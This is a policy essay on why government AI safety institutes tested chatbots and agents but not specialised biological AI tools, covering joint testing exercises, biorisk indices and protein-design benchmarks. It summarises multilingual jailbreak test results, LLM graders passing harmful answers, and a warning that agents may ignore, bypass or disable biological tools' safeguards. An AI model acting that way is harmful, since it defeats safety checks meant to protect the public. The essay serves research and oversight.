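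The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research on advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It does not define "advanced AI". Members promised to work "in line with our mandates", so no member had to go beyond its own remit.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to defining "advanced AI" in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), where the term includes frontier AI, dual-use foundation models, general-purpose AI models and advanced generative AI. The list seems to combine the members' own terms, since "frontier AI" was the British term, "dual-use foundation models" came from Biden's executive order, and "general-purpose AI models" is the term in EU law. The members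 added that advanced systems have capabilities "across a broad range of contexts", which rules out most narrow AI.

The European Commission says its AI Office coordinated this statement with the UK. British officials therefore helped write a description of advanced AI that left out harmful narrow models, although their own institute had included them in its definition nine months earlier. The statement cites the Bletchley Declaration as background but does not cite the declaration's clause on narrow AI.

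The members did commit money to one subject that extends beyond LLMs. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists more than $11 million in pledges from governments and philanthropies for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and impersonations. The largest pledge was South Korea's, at $7.2 million over four years. The main concerns were child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images and fraud, which police already knew well.

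### What the members tested

| Exercise | Systems tested | Subjects | Languages | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One LLM: Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, academic knowledge | 14 in one test | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two LLMs: Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, hacking | 10 | All ten members, to varying degrees |
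| July 2025 | Agents built on unnamed LLMs | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 | All members except the United States |

The 2024 pilot was a trial run to see whether three institutes could give the same model the same test and get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

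The three institutes' results did not match at first. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team scored Llama at 89.9%, while the British and American teams got about 95% and 96%. When the teams compared code, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the American team, which had spent the most time refining its instructions to the model, got the highest. It was reasonable to start with easy tests, since the teams' results differed even on school mathematics.

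The American team also found that Llama did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The February 2025 exercise then focused mainly on language. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that members translated about 6,000 prompts to test whether a model's safeguards held up outside English.

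The full results are in Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The team did not disclose which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these.

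The team also had another LLM grade the answers, and its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The LLM had often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The human reviewers also ran into problems. The Canadians, who checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about copyright in *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016.

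The British institute ran separate hacking tests on Mistral Large, using the public benchmark Cybench and another from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The members concluded from the whole exercise that they needed human experts in each language, more detailed marking criteria, and a common technical set-up agreed in advance.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which can use software tools to do damage that a chatbot can only describe. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and the UK led the work on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes this as the largest exercise the network's members had run.

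*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the better of two agents behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the language, while the other did so in 14% to 35%. These figures overstate the danger, because the reviewers also failed an agent that refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not use its tools. Two LLM judges disagreed with the human reviewers even more often than the judge in February had.

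The British, European and Australian members ran the hacking strand, which was mainly about how to set up a test. Raising an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The test used American code for Cybench, although the US did not take part.

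There were few public safety tests for agents, so the participants made their own. They turned questions for chatbots into instructions for agents, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They wrote simulated tools by hand, and Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks. They then translated about 1,000 tools. The comparison is useful for biology because it shows that the members would put a good deal of work into a new kind of test when they thought the subject mattered. But testing agents was an easier step than testing protein models, since agents take instructions in ordinary language.

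None of the exercises had a strand on chemical or biological weapons, even for LLMs. Yet in February 2025 the network's members had named chemical and biological capabilities, along with cybersecurity, as areas where robust evaluations were especially important.

### Losing the word "safety"

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and presents public trust as a way to get more people to adopt AI. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

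The new name does not exclude any type of AI. "Advanced AI" was already the members' usual term, and they still had no agreed definition of it. But the Bletchley countries had included narrow AI because of the harm it could do, and a network whose stated purpose is to measure capabilities and encourage adoption has less reason to look for dangerous narrow tools that few businesses will buy.

The US agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

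The members finished their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for organisations outside government that test large language models on existing benchmarks, with software or another LLM doing the marking. The members left out several other methods but said they might cover them later. These include tests of agents, assessments that need specialist expertise, and human uplift studies, which would suit protein-design tools better than automated marking does.

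The members also warned that automating the marking can create "selection pressure" towards things that a machine can readily score. This warning applies to more than the choice of exam questions.

### Why LLMs suit a shared exercise

LLMs accept and return ordinary text, so a member can send the same questions to Llama, Gemma or Mistral Large with hardly any changes. The two software packages the members used, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are built around exchanging text in this way. Specialised biology tools have no common format. For example, ProteinMPNN returns a sequence and RFdiffusion returns a structure, so a test written for one would be useless for the other.

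Every member could also contribute to the February 2025 exercise. Kenya could check Kiswahili and Canada could check Cantonese without a large budget or a biology laboratory. In a joint test of protein models, the members with the relevant specialists would probably have done most of the work, which would have undermined the network's priority of inclusion.

Public availability is only part of the explanation. The three models that the members named in 2024 and 2025 all had open weights, so no institute had to ask a company for access. This explains why they tested Llama rather than Claude, but not why they tested it rather than RFdiffusion or Meta's ESM-2, which are also free to download and need far less computing power than a model with 405 billion parameters.

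Biologists have public benchmarks for how well protein models predict structures or the effects of mutations, and any member with a graphics processor could run some of them. But these mostly measure scientific usefulness, whereas the jailbreak and fraud prompts that the network used were written to test safety. To test protein models for safety, members would have had to decide what counted as a dangerous result and whether to share it.

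Sensitive test material would have been awkward for the institutes to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a paper by Canada's institute as recommending that evaluators be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. When the US launched the network, it also set up a taskforce of its own agencies to test AI for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones. Governments that keep such work within their own agencies will naturally choose less sensitive subjects for an exercise with nine partners. This would discourage joint biological tests of both chatbots and protein models.

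The members also had limited staff and money. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, they listed what to prioritise when resources are short as an open question. France's institute later suggested starting with tests whose results could change a decision. By that standard, testing a protein model would be a better choice than running a saturated test of school mathematics, at least for an institute prepared to act on the results.

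### Members with different jobs

The members' contributions suggest that they wanted different things from the network. Singapore's institute ran most of the language tests and in 2026 wrote about testing complete AI systems, including their surrounding software, under realistic conditions. A bank or hospital needs the results of such tests before it deploys a chatbot. Japan helped lead the February 2025 exercise and reran the tests in Japanese to see whether a different technical set-up changed the results.

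South Korea's institute had similar concerns. Yoo (2025), in *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*, reported that the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, described the joint tests in terms of vulnerabilities related to language and culture. Korea AISI listed multilingual and multicultural performance, harmful content and bias, and cybersecurity among the possible topics for the next exercise. A country worried that American and European chatbots will serve its people badly has a good reason to test LLMs, regardless of its views on protein design.

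India was not a member of the network, although the network had planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. The membership list still had the original ten names that July.

The EU AI Office is in a different position because its scope is partly set by law. The office, which is part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules on models, and these apply only to general-purpose AI models. The Act defines them by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to CSIS, Article 56 made the office responsible for developing codes of practice by May 2025, under which companies would assess and manage "systemic" risks from the most advanced of these models.

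The Act regulates some narrow AI, such as software for screening job applicants, but based on how people use it, and national authorities do most of the supervising. RFdiffusion falls outside the rules on models unless someone can show it is general enough. A large biological foundation model would be more likely to count as general-purpose, for the reasons Bengio's group gave for AlphaFold 3, but the office would have to defend that reading against any company that disagreed.

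The EU AI Act's rules on models cover only general-purpose ones, and only the EU's legislators could extend them to narrow models, whatever the AI Office's budget or its director's interest in biosecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) accordingly describes the Office's contribution to the network as expertise in evaluating general-purpose AI models.

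The limit applies to what the office can require of companies, not to whether it can join a voluntary study of protein models. The EU's law also did not bind the other nine members. They had divided each exercise among willing members and had run the one on agents without the United States. The UK's definition of advanced AI covered harmful narrow models, so its institute could have proposed a biology strand for any members who wanted one. After the Seoul meeting in July 2026, the members chose agents as the main subject of their next guidance.

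## Why specialised tools are harder to test

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised the UK government against relying on direct tests of biological tools for the time being, for several reasons, including the tools' lack of a common format. The Centre thought the risks from these tools were growing quickly and wanted the government to do more about them. Smith, Rose and colleagues explained why they preferred to start by reading the scientific literature in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*.

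They were writing before the AI Safety Institute changed its name in February 2025. They used "evaluation" to mean a direct test of a model, either automated or through red-teaming by people.

### One test for many tools

A test for one specialised tool carries over poorly to another. Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of testing whether a protein-design tool could design new toxins, a test that would be useless for genome assembly software because it does not design proteins. The tester also has to be good at using the tool, because a clumsy user may get a harmless answer from a dangerous model. Someone who has learned to probe one chatbot can usually probe the next, but skill with a protein tool is less help with a model trained on DNA.

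The argument that specialised tools are harder to test is strong for tools that do different jobs and much weaker for tools that do the same job. *ViroBench* (2026), for example, is a single benchmark on the genetics of viruses that covers 66 models trained on DNA or RNA. Many biological tools were also built from the same models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of them by retraining an existing model, and 58 of those came from a version of Meta's ESM-2. A government that examined ESM-2 closely would learn something about all 58, but would still have to check what the retraining added.

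So an institute would need roughly one set of tests for each family of tools, and researchers have sorted the tools into eight or nine families. That is a lot of work, but the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff.

### Finding the developers

A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, whereas universities and firms in many countries build the leading biological tools. The UK institute could ask OpenAI for early access to its next model, but it could not know which of several hundred laboratories was about to publish an important biological tool.

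Halstead agreed with the Centre in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, and saw further problems. Voluntary standards are harder to maintain among a large and varied group of developers, and some developers might move to another country to avoid binding rules. Biologists also have a strong tradition of open science, which makes most safeguards easy to remove.

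Epoch AI found that universities had produced the great majority of the models in its database. Companies had a much larger share of the 72 models it classed as notable, for reasons such as frequent citation by other scientists, but the chatbots in that group exaggerate the companies' share. Still, Google DeepMind and Meta had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on testing, so the safety institute could have started with their protein models.

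Scattered developers are mainly an obstacle to testing before release. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, a tester can download them without asking anyone. Testing at that point would be too late to stop others from downloading them, but the government would at least learn which tools to worry about.

### What compute thresholds miss

Governments have often used training compute to identify the most advanced models. According to Smith and colleagues, AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The table shows three official thresholds as multiples of that figure.

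| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applied | Multiple of AlphaFold 2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Biden's 2023 order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | About 33 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | About 3,300 |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's 2023 order, for other models | About 33,000 |

AlphaFold 2 used about 3% of the compute needed to reach the lowest threshold and 0.003% of that needed to reach the highest. A threshold can therefore miss the best-known model in the field. AlphaFold 2 is not especially dangerous, so this example does not show that a threshold would miss a dangerous tool.

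When Halstead wrote, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute: ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Galactica. No biological tool had reached 10²⁵. ESM3 used just over 10²⁴, more than 300 times as much as AlphaFold 2, but that does not mean it was 300 times as capable or as risky.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 10²¹ would include AlphaFold 2 and many tools that could hardly hurt anyone, but would still exclude other tools. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴. Its researchers concluded that the supply of good data holds biological AI back more than compute does. Similarly, *ViroBench* found that training on a diverse mixture of species improved models' grasp of viral genetics more than making them bigger did.

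Maiwald and colleagues found that the largest of their ESM-2 models predicted the effects of mutations considerably better than the smallest. Compute can therefore help to rank models in the same family, but it is a poor way to compare a protein-design tool with a model that predicts how a virus will evolve. An institute deciding what to test would have to make that kind of comparison.

### Attackers and hazardous tests

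Smith and colleagues did not think anyone understood the threat well enough for a government to rank tools by how much they would help someone build a weapon, which it might try if compute does not identify the risky ones. Tools for designing molecules and tools for simulating experiments would help at different stages, and it was unclear which stage held attackers back most. That probably also depends on the attacker. A group with little money might gain most from tools that save resources, while a well-funded group might gain most from tools that help it design something new.

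*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, has the same difficulty. Its risk tiers combine what a tool can do, how easily people can get it, and how bad the consequences could be. The tiers also depend on context, since the same ability can serve ordinary drug research or contribute to an attack.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advised governments to begin, without settling all these questions, by looking for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Their reason was that a disease that spreads can do far more harm than a toxin that does not. They also proposed adapting to AI the categories of risky laboratory experiments that biologists have developed over decades. This would help testers decide where to look first, but not estimate how likely an attack was.

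Governments have also lacked a settled account of the threat from chatbots, but the UK institute still ran its studies of novices.

The Centre's last argument is harder to answer. A realistic test might require the tester to do part of the work of developing a weapon, and the written test would then show other people how to do it. Halstead explained that this problem is worse for biological tools than for chatbots, because chatbot testers mostly want to know whether the chatbot will help a non-expert obtain or use dangerous information that experts already have, while testers of a design tool may have to find out whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has yet. Confirming the result could mean making the dangerous thing in a laboratory.

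More money or staff would not remove that hazard. But the hazard is most serious in the most ambitious tests, and a government can learn a good deal about a model without asking it to design anything harmful.

### The Centre's alternative

The Centre recommended that officials regularly survey the whole range of biological tools by reading published research and consulting experts. Because this takes far fewer resources per tool than testing, officials would not have to guess in advance which few tools deserved attention. If the survey found a high-risk group, and published research was not enough to determine how dangerous its models were, specialists could red-team them. What the specialists learned could help them write automated tests.

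In the first stage Halstead described, a government would list the dangerous abilities a tool might have, estimate how much risk each would create, and search the literature for signs that released tools have them. It would keep the results private, because a list of the most worrying tools could also attract people who want to misuse them.

A literature review can only find what has been published. It will miss a dangerous ability that the developer never checked for, and little may have been published about a new model. The Centre accepted that some tools would need direct tests for reasons like these.

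In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues asked the science department to lead the assessment and the AI Safety Institute to take part. They also asked for voluntary guidelines for developers and research on safeguards. They did not propose regulation because they thought the risks and possible remedies were still too poorly understood.

No government has announced a regular assessment of this kind. The UK institute may have done some of the work in private, since Halstead reported that it was supporting research on the risks of biological tools but had said little about that research. In December 2024 the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins mentioned review-based assessment to the US institute as one way to scrutinise biological models. The US guidance that followed in January 2025 did not cover those models.

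The closest thing to official adoption was the National Academies study that Biden had ordered the Defense Department to commission. The resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), was an expert review of what biological tools could do, and it described their ability to model how pathogens cause disease as limited. But it was a single study, and the Centre had wanted a recurring one because the tools change so fast. Researchers have since designed the bacteria-infecting viruses that the International AI Safety Report describes. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs they made worked.

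### The Global Risk Index

The Centre then helped carry out the kind of assessment it had recommended. Toby Webster and two colleagues at RAND worked with three people from the Centre to produce the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools in 2025. RAND called the index the first of its kind.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. The Centre had worried about the variety of tools, and these categories let the researchers compare similar ones. They found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts, and judged that 367 might be at the frontier of their category. From these, they chose 57 for close study, aiming for a mixture of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant abilities. They then scored each tool on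 those abilities, its maturity and its availability, and combined the scores.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites this work as stating that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These percentages represent 13 of 57 tools and 8 of those 13, so one more or one fewer fully open-source tool among the 13 would change the second percentage by almost eight points.

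The 23% also covers only the 57 tools, which the team selected partly for their misuse-relevant abilities. The 13 red tools are only about 1% of the 1,131 it found. Some of the others might have scored red on a closer look, but most are probably harmless. As Halstead wrote, "most AI-enabled biological tools present limited risks".

The index supports the Centre's claim that developers are scattered. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and even the final 57 came from 24. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so an assessment from the time of the Bletchley summit would have missed them.

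The index shows that an assessment on this scale is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. Nobody ran the tools to check whether those rated red were as dangerous as their published descriptions implied, and the organisation that had argued for the method was also a partner in trying it. The team itself recommended further work, and Zakaria listed testing and red-teaming the priority tools among the urgent next steps. The Centre had proposed the same order, with scoring first and testing afterwards.

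RAND is now building a version of the risk index that it can update continuously. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a website that will publish general summaries but share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. An AI model will help staff screen new tools, and developers will be able to estimate the risk of their own models with an online calculator. Trusted governments will be able to read the kind of assessment the Centre wanted, although a research organisation will run the observatory.

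### How many tools have safeguards

The International AI Safety Report also cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. The source appears to be an earlier Epoch AI dataset. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had protections such as data filtering, access controls or tests for dangerous abilities. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more protections.

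Epoch AI's later and larger database gives almost the same figure, 3.2%, but it includes chatbots, which account for more than half of the models with safeguards. In that database, 95% of frontier LLMs had at least one safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17. Developers had reported pre-release tests for dangerous biological abilities in only about nine models other than frontier LLMs.

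These percentages do not measure danger. Epoch AI's total includes software that needs no biosecurity safeguard, such as programs that predict whether a drug will dissolve in water. The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure. Developers may also have taken precautions that they did not write about, and Epoch AI did not try to judge whether the documented safeguards work.

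*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on how to review such research before it starts, describes existing safeguards as ad hoc, with no outside testing to confirm they work. It also finds no binding rules requiring safeguards at universities or companies.

### Direct tests of biological models

When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside party had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. That changed in October 2025, when *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) set out a framework for testing such models. Wei, Che and their colleagues worked at the AI company Scale AI, two universities, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

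Researchers wanted to know whether leaving data about dangerous viruses out of training makes a model safe to release. They studied a version of the DNA model Evo 2 whose developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The tests covered these viruses' genetic sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease the viruses cause. The researchers used existing public datasets, so nobody had to make a virus or ask the model to design one.

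The filter offered only partial protection, because a modest amount of further training let Evo 2 recover some of what its developers had withheld. That training carried over easily to closely related viruses but much less well to distant ones, and the team saw no significant improvement in one of the two distant cases. The model's predictions about mutations also remained weak. Their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The team concluded that developers should not rely on filtering alone, which is a narrower claim than saying that Evo 2 is dangerous.

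Wei's team could not tell how well Evo 2 would have performed without data filtering. A year later, Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison because they had also trained unfiltered models. For mutations, they used measurements from 31 published sets of experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The filter's effect varied a good deal between virus families. In the largest model, performance clearly dropped for only one family, the retroviruses, and barely dropped for two others.

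Sophie Rose, one of the people at the Centre who had advised against direct testing, had by then moved to the UK institute and co-wrote this study. This need not mean she had changed her mind, since the Centre had objected to building a comprehensive set of tests in the near term and had always allowed for testing a few tools later.

Both studies avoided the worst hazard by measuring a model's knowledge against results that scientists had already published. As a result, the scores are weak evidence of whether someone could use the model to cause harm. Performance on a computer can also be a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory. In one well-known case, researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that the software that screens DNA orders missed them. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that the redesigned proteins were not active enough when scientists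 tested them, and that the software could be patched.

UK AISI has taken on this problem by advertising for a scientist to evaluate the "risk-relevant capabilities of specialised biological models" (*Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, deadline 6 September 2026). The scientist would use published experiments, expert review and, where appropriate, outside laboratories to find out whether good results on a computer hold up in practice. The scientist would also decide which new biological models the institute should investigate. This is close to the Centre's plan, with the literature guiding the choice of tests.

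### How much the difficulty explains

Specialised tools are harder to test than chatbots, and several organisations have given this as their reason for leaving them out. The US institute did so in its January 2025 guidance, and G42 cited a lack of prior research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, excludes biological foundation models from its tests because there were no standardised benchmarks for them, but calls them a critical area for the future. Since an American government body, an Emirati company and a Chinese laboratory all gave similar reasons, the difficulty is probably genuine.

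However, testing chatbots for dangerous abilities was also an immature science in 2023, and the network's first joint test a year later still produced mismatched scores. Frosst, Hooker and their co-authors (2024) reviewed research on the biological risks of chatbots and biological tools, and found all of it young, often speculative and limited in its methods. Two of them worked for Cohere, which sells language models and had an interest in playing down the danger, but they applied the criticism to both kinds of AI.

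Some of these weaknesses persist. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, chatbots quickly reach near-maximum scores on public benchmarks, and it is unclear what those scores imply about weapons. In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI set up a group to make biological tests of both general-purpose and biological models easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that changing only how long a model reasons can change its score, and that no existing type of test measures biological risk directly.

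In 2023, methods for testing chatbots and biological tools were both immature, and governments invested almost entirely in testing chatbots. That investment in staff, software and trials is part of the reason chatbots became easier to test. Some of the difficulty of testing biological tools that officials cited in 2025 was therefore a result of the earlier choice.

Starting with chatbots was still reasonable. They were easier to question, a few companies controlled the best ones, and testers could begin with harmless exam questions. These reasons explain much of what the institutes did in the first year or so.

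After that, the explanation is less convincing. ESM-2 and the main public collection of mutation experiments that Maiwald and colleagues used were both available in 2023, and the study needed no new laboratory technique. Finding qualified people was probably harder. Aharony, who argues for more research of this kind, says that few scientists have the right skills and many of those who do earn large salaries in industry. The institute's advertisement asked for expertise in both machine learning and computational biology, and the highest level of security vetting. Even so, Aharony thought a few researchers might be able to close the gap in a year, though it might instead require a whole new field.

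The difficulty of testing also cannot explain why governments did so little of the easier work of surveying tools. The Centre had offered them a survey method that avoided most of the testing problems it had described, and a team with six named members showed that the method could cover more than a thousand tools. A government that put off testing because of the hazards or cost could have commissioned the same survey in 2024.

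The difficulty of testing specialised tools doesn't explain the narrow definitions either. The British officials who left AlphaFold out of frontier AI in October 2023 did not mention any problem with testing it. The commitments that companies made in Seoul to assess their models would have allowed them to assess a protein model by reviewing the literature and consulting experts. The earliest written complaints about the difficulty of testing came after the narrow definitions were in place.

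## Whether testing general-purpose models also covers specialised tools

Tests of chatbots might catch the danger from specialised tools indirectly, in which case governments lost little by leaving protein models out. No government or company has given this argument in full as its reason for the narrow scope, but British officials, Halstead and Bengio's group have together made most of it. The combined argument is a better defence of that scope than the brief reasons in the official documents.

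### The argument

1. General-purpose models improve faster than specialised tools, so new dangers are most likely to appear there.
2. General-purpose models reach far more people, most of whom could not use a specialised tool.
3. If unskilled people do come to use specialised tools, it will be because a general-purpose model operates the tools for them.
4. A government that tests general-purpose models will therefore catch most of the new danger, including most of the danger from the tools.

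The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that unskilled people account for most of the added risk. Someone who already knows how to use RFdiffusion does not need a chatbot to run it.

The evidence of rapid improvement is strong for general-purpose models but mixed for specialised tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review co-written by Frosst and Hooker of Cohere, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) expected biological tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other AI, because biological data is expensive to produce and much of it is proprietary. Yet protein design has moved quickly. In the Anthropic paper *Autonomous de novo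 protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) notes that designers can now find a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, for many targets by testing only tens of designs.

The claim about reach is easier to accept. In 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He thought a general-purpose model could remove that barrier by taking a request in plain language, choosing and running the right tool, and explaining the result, but he judged such systems too immature at the time to do this for a novice.

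### Agents that operate biological tools

SecureBio has since built two benchmarks of what LLM agents can do in biology. The first, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models three practical tasks, such as writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model outscored the median biologist, excluding questions the models refused. In a laboratory check, a model's code ran the robot correctly in all three attempts, after a person had passed back the error messages.

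The comparison with biologists favours the models because the biologists had to write code for jobs they would normally do by hand or with dedicated software, and some of their errors were programming errors. The tasks involved ordinary software rather than biological AI tools, so ABC-Bench does not show whether an agent could use a protein-design model.

The second benchmark, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), addresses that question. It tested 15 LLMs on a protein-design job with an obvious potential for misuse, and withheld the details that would make it dangerous. The job had one planning task and eight practical tasks, two of which required an agent to run ProteinMPNN or interpret AlphaFold 3 results. Eleven experts did three of the nine tasks without AI help. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the experts and the two strongest models.

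| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole job | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Run the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the most promising designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models were better at planning and at reading results, while the experts did about as well as the models at running the tool. Experience with such tools seemed to help, since experts who had it averaged 0.94 on that task and the others averaged 0.72. But the less experienced group had only four people, and their scores varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

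These results do not show that an agent can do the job alone. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the steps to estimate how often it would complete them all. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four steps and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the others, which gives just under 3%. This is a rough estimate based on ten runs per step. A person who checked the work and tried again would do better. SecureBio had installed the tools in advance, so an agent that had to install them itself would probably do worse.

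Those models are already old. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows after OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests. RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They found the agents they tested capable of "initial interactions" with such tools and called for targeted tests of their design abilities. Companies are also encouraging the use of agents with these tools for ordinary research. Shanehsazzadeh's team at Anthropic wrote the working knowledge of a binder-design project into a single prompt to find out how much of the expertise and labour an agent could supply.

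AI companies now accept that agents could make biological tools easier to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, described two dangers in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026. Agents may lower the barriers to using existing biological abilities by choosing tools, fixing errors and translating inputs and outputs. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping already skilled people design something worse than they otherwise could.

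One passage of the brief strengthens the case for concentrating on general-purpose models. The Forum, citing experiments at RAND, warned that a biological tool's safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. If so, the chatbot is a better place than the tool to stop a novice. In the ABLE results, for example, seven of the 15 LLMs refused every task, and all seven were from Anthropic or OpenAI.

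### When a general-purpose model designs the protein itself

The defence would be stronger still if general-purpose models could do the work of specialised tools without using them. They have begun to, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, which reports that GPT-6 models can design the structures and sequences of new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

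In one laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins intended to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for every target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. In another experiment, OpenAI's models wrote new sequences for parts of antibodies and similar proteins. About 70% of one set and 66% of the other bound their targets, but this task was easier because the starting proteins already worked.

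OpenAI also used MotifBench, a computational benchmark on which a model designs proteins around a specified structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI has not yet checked these designs in a laboratory. It nonetheless wrote that the internal model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks", as quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026).

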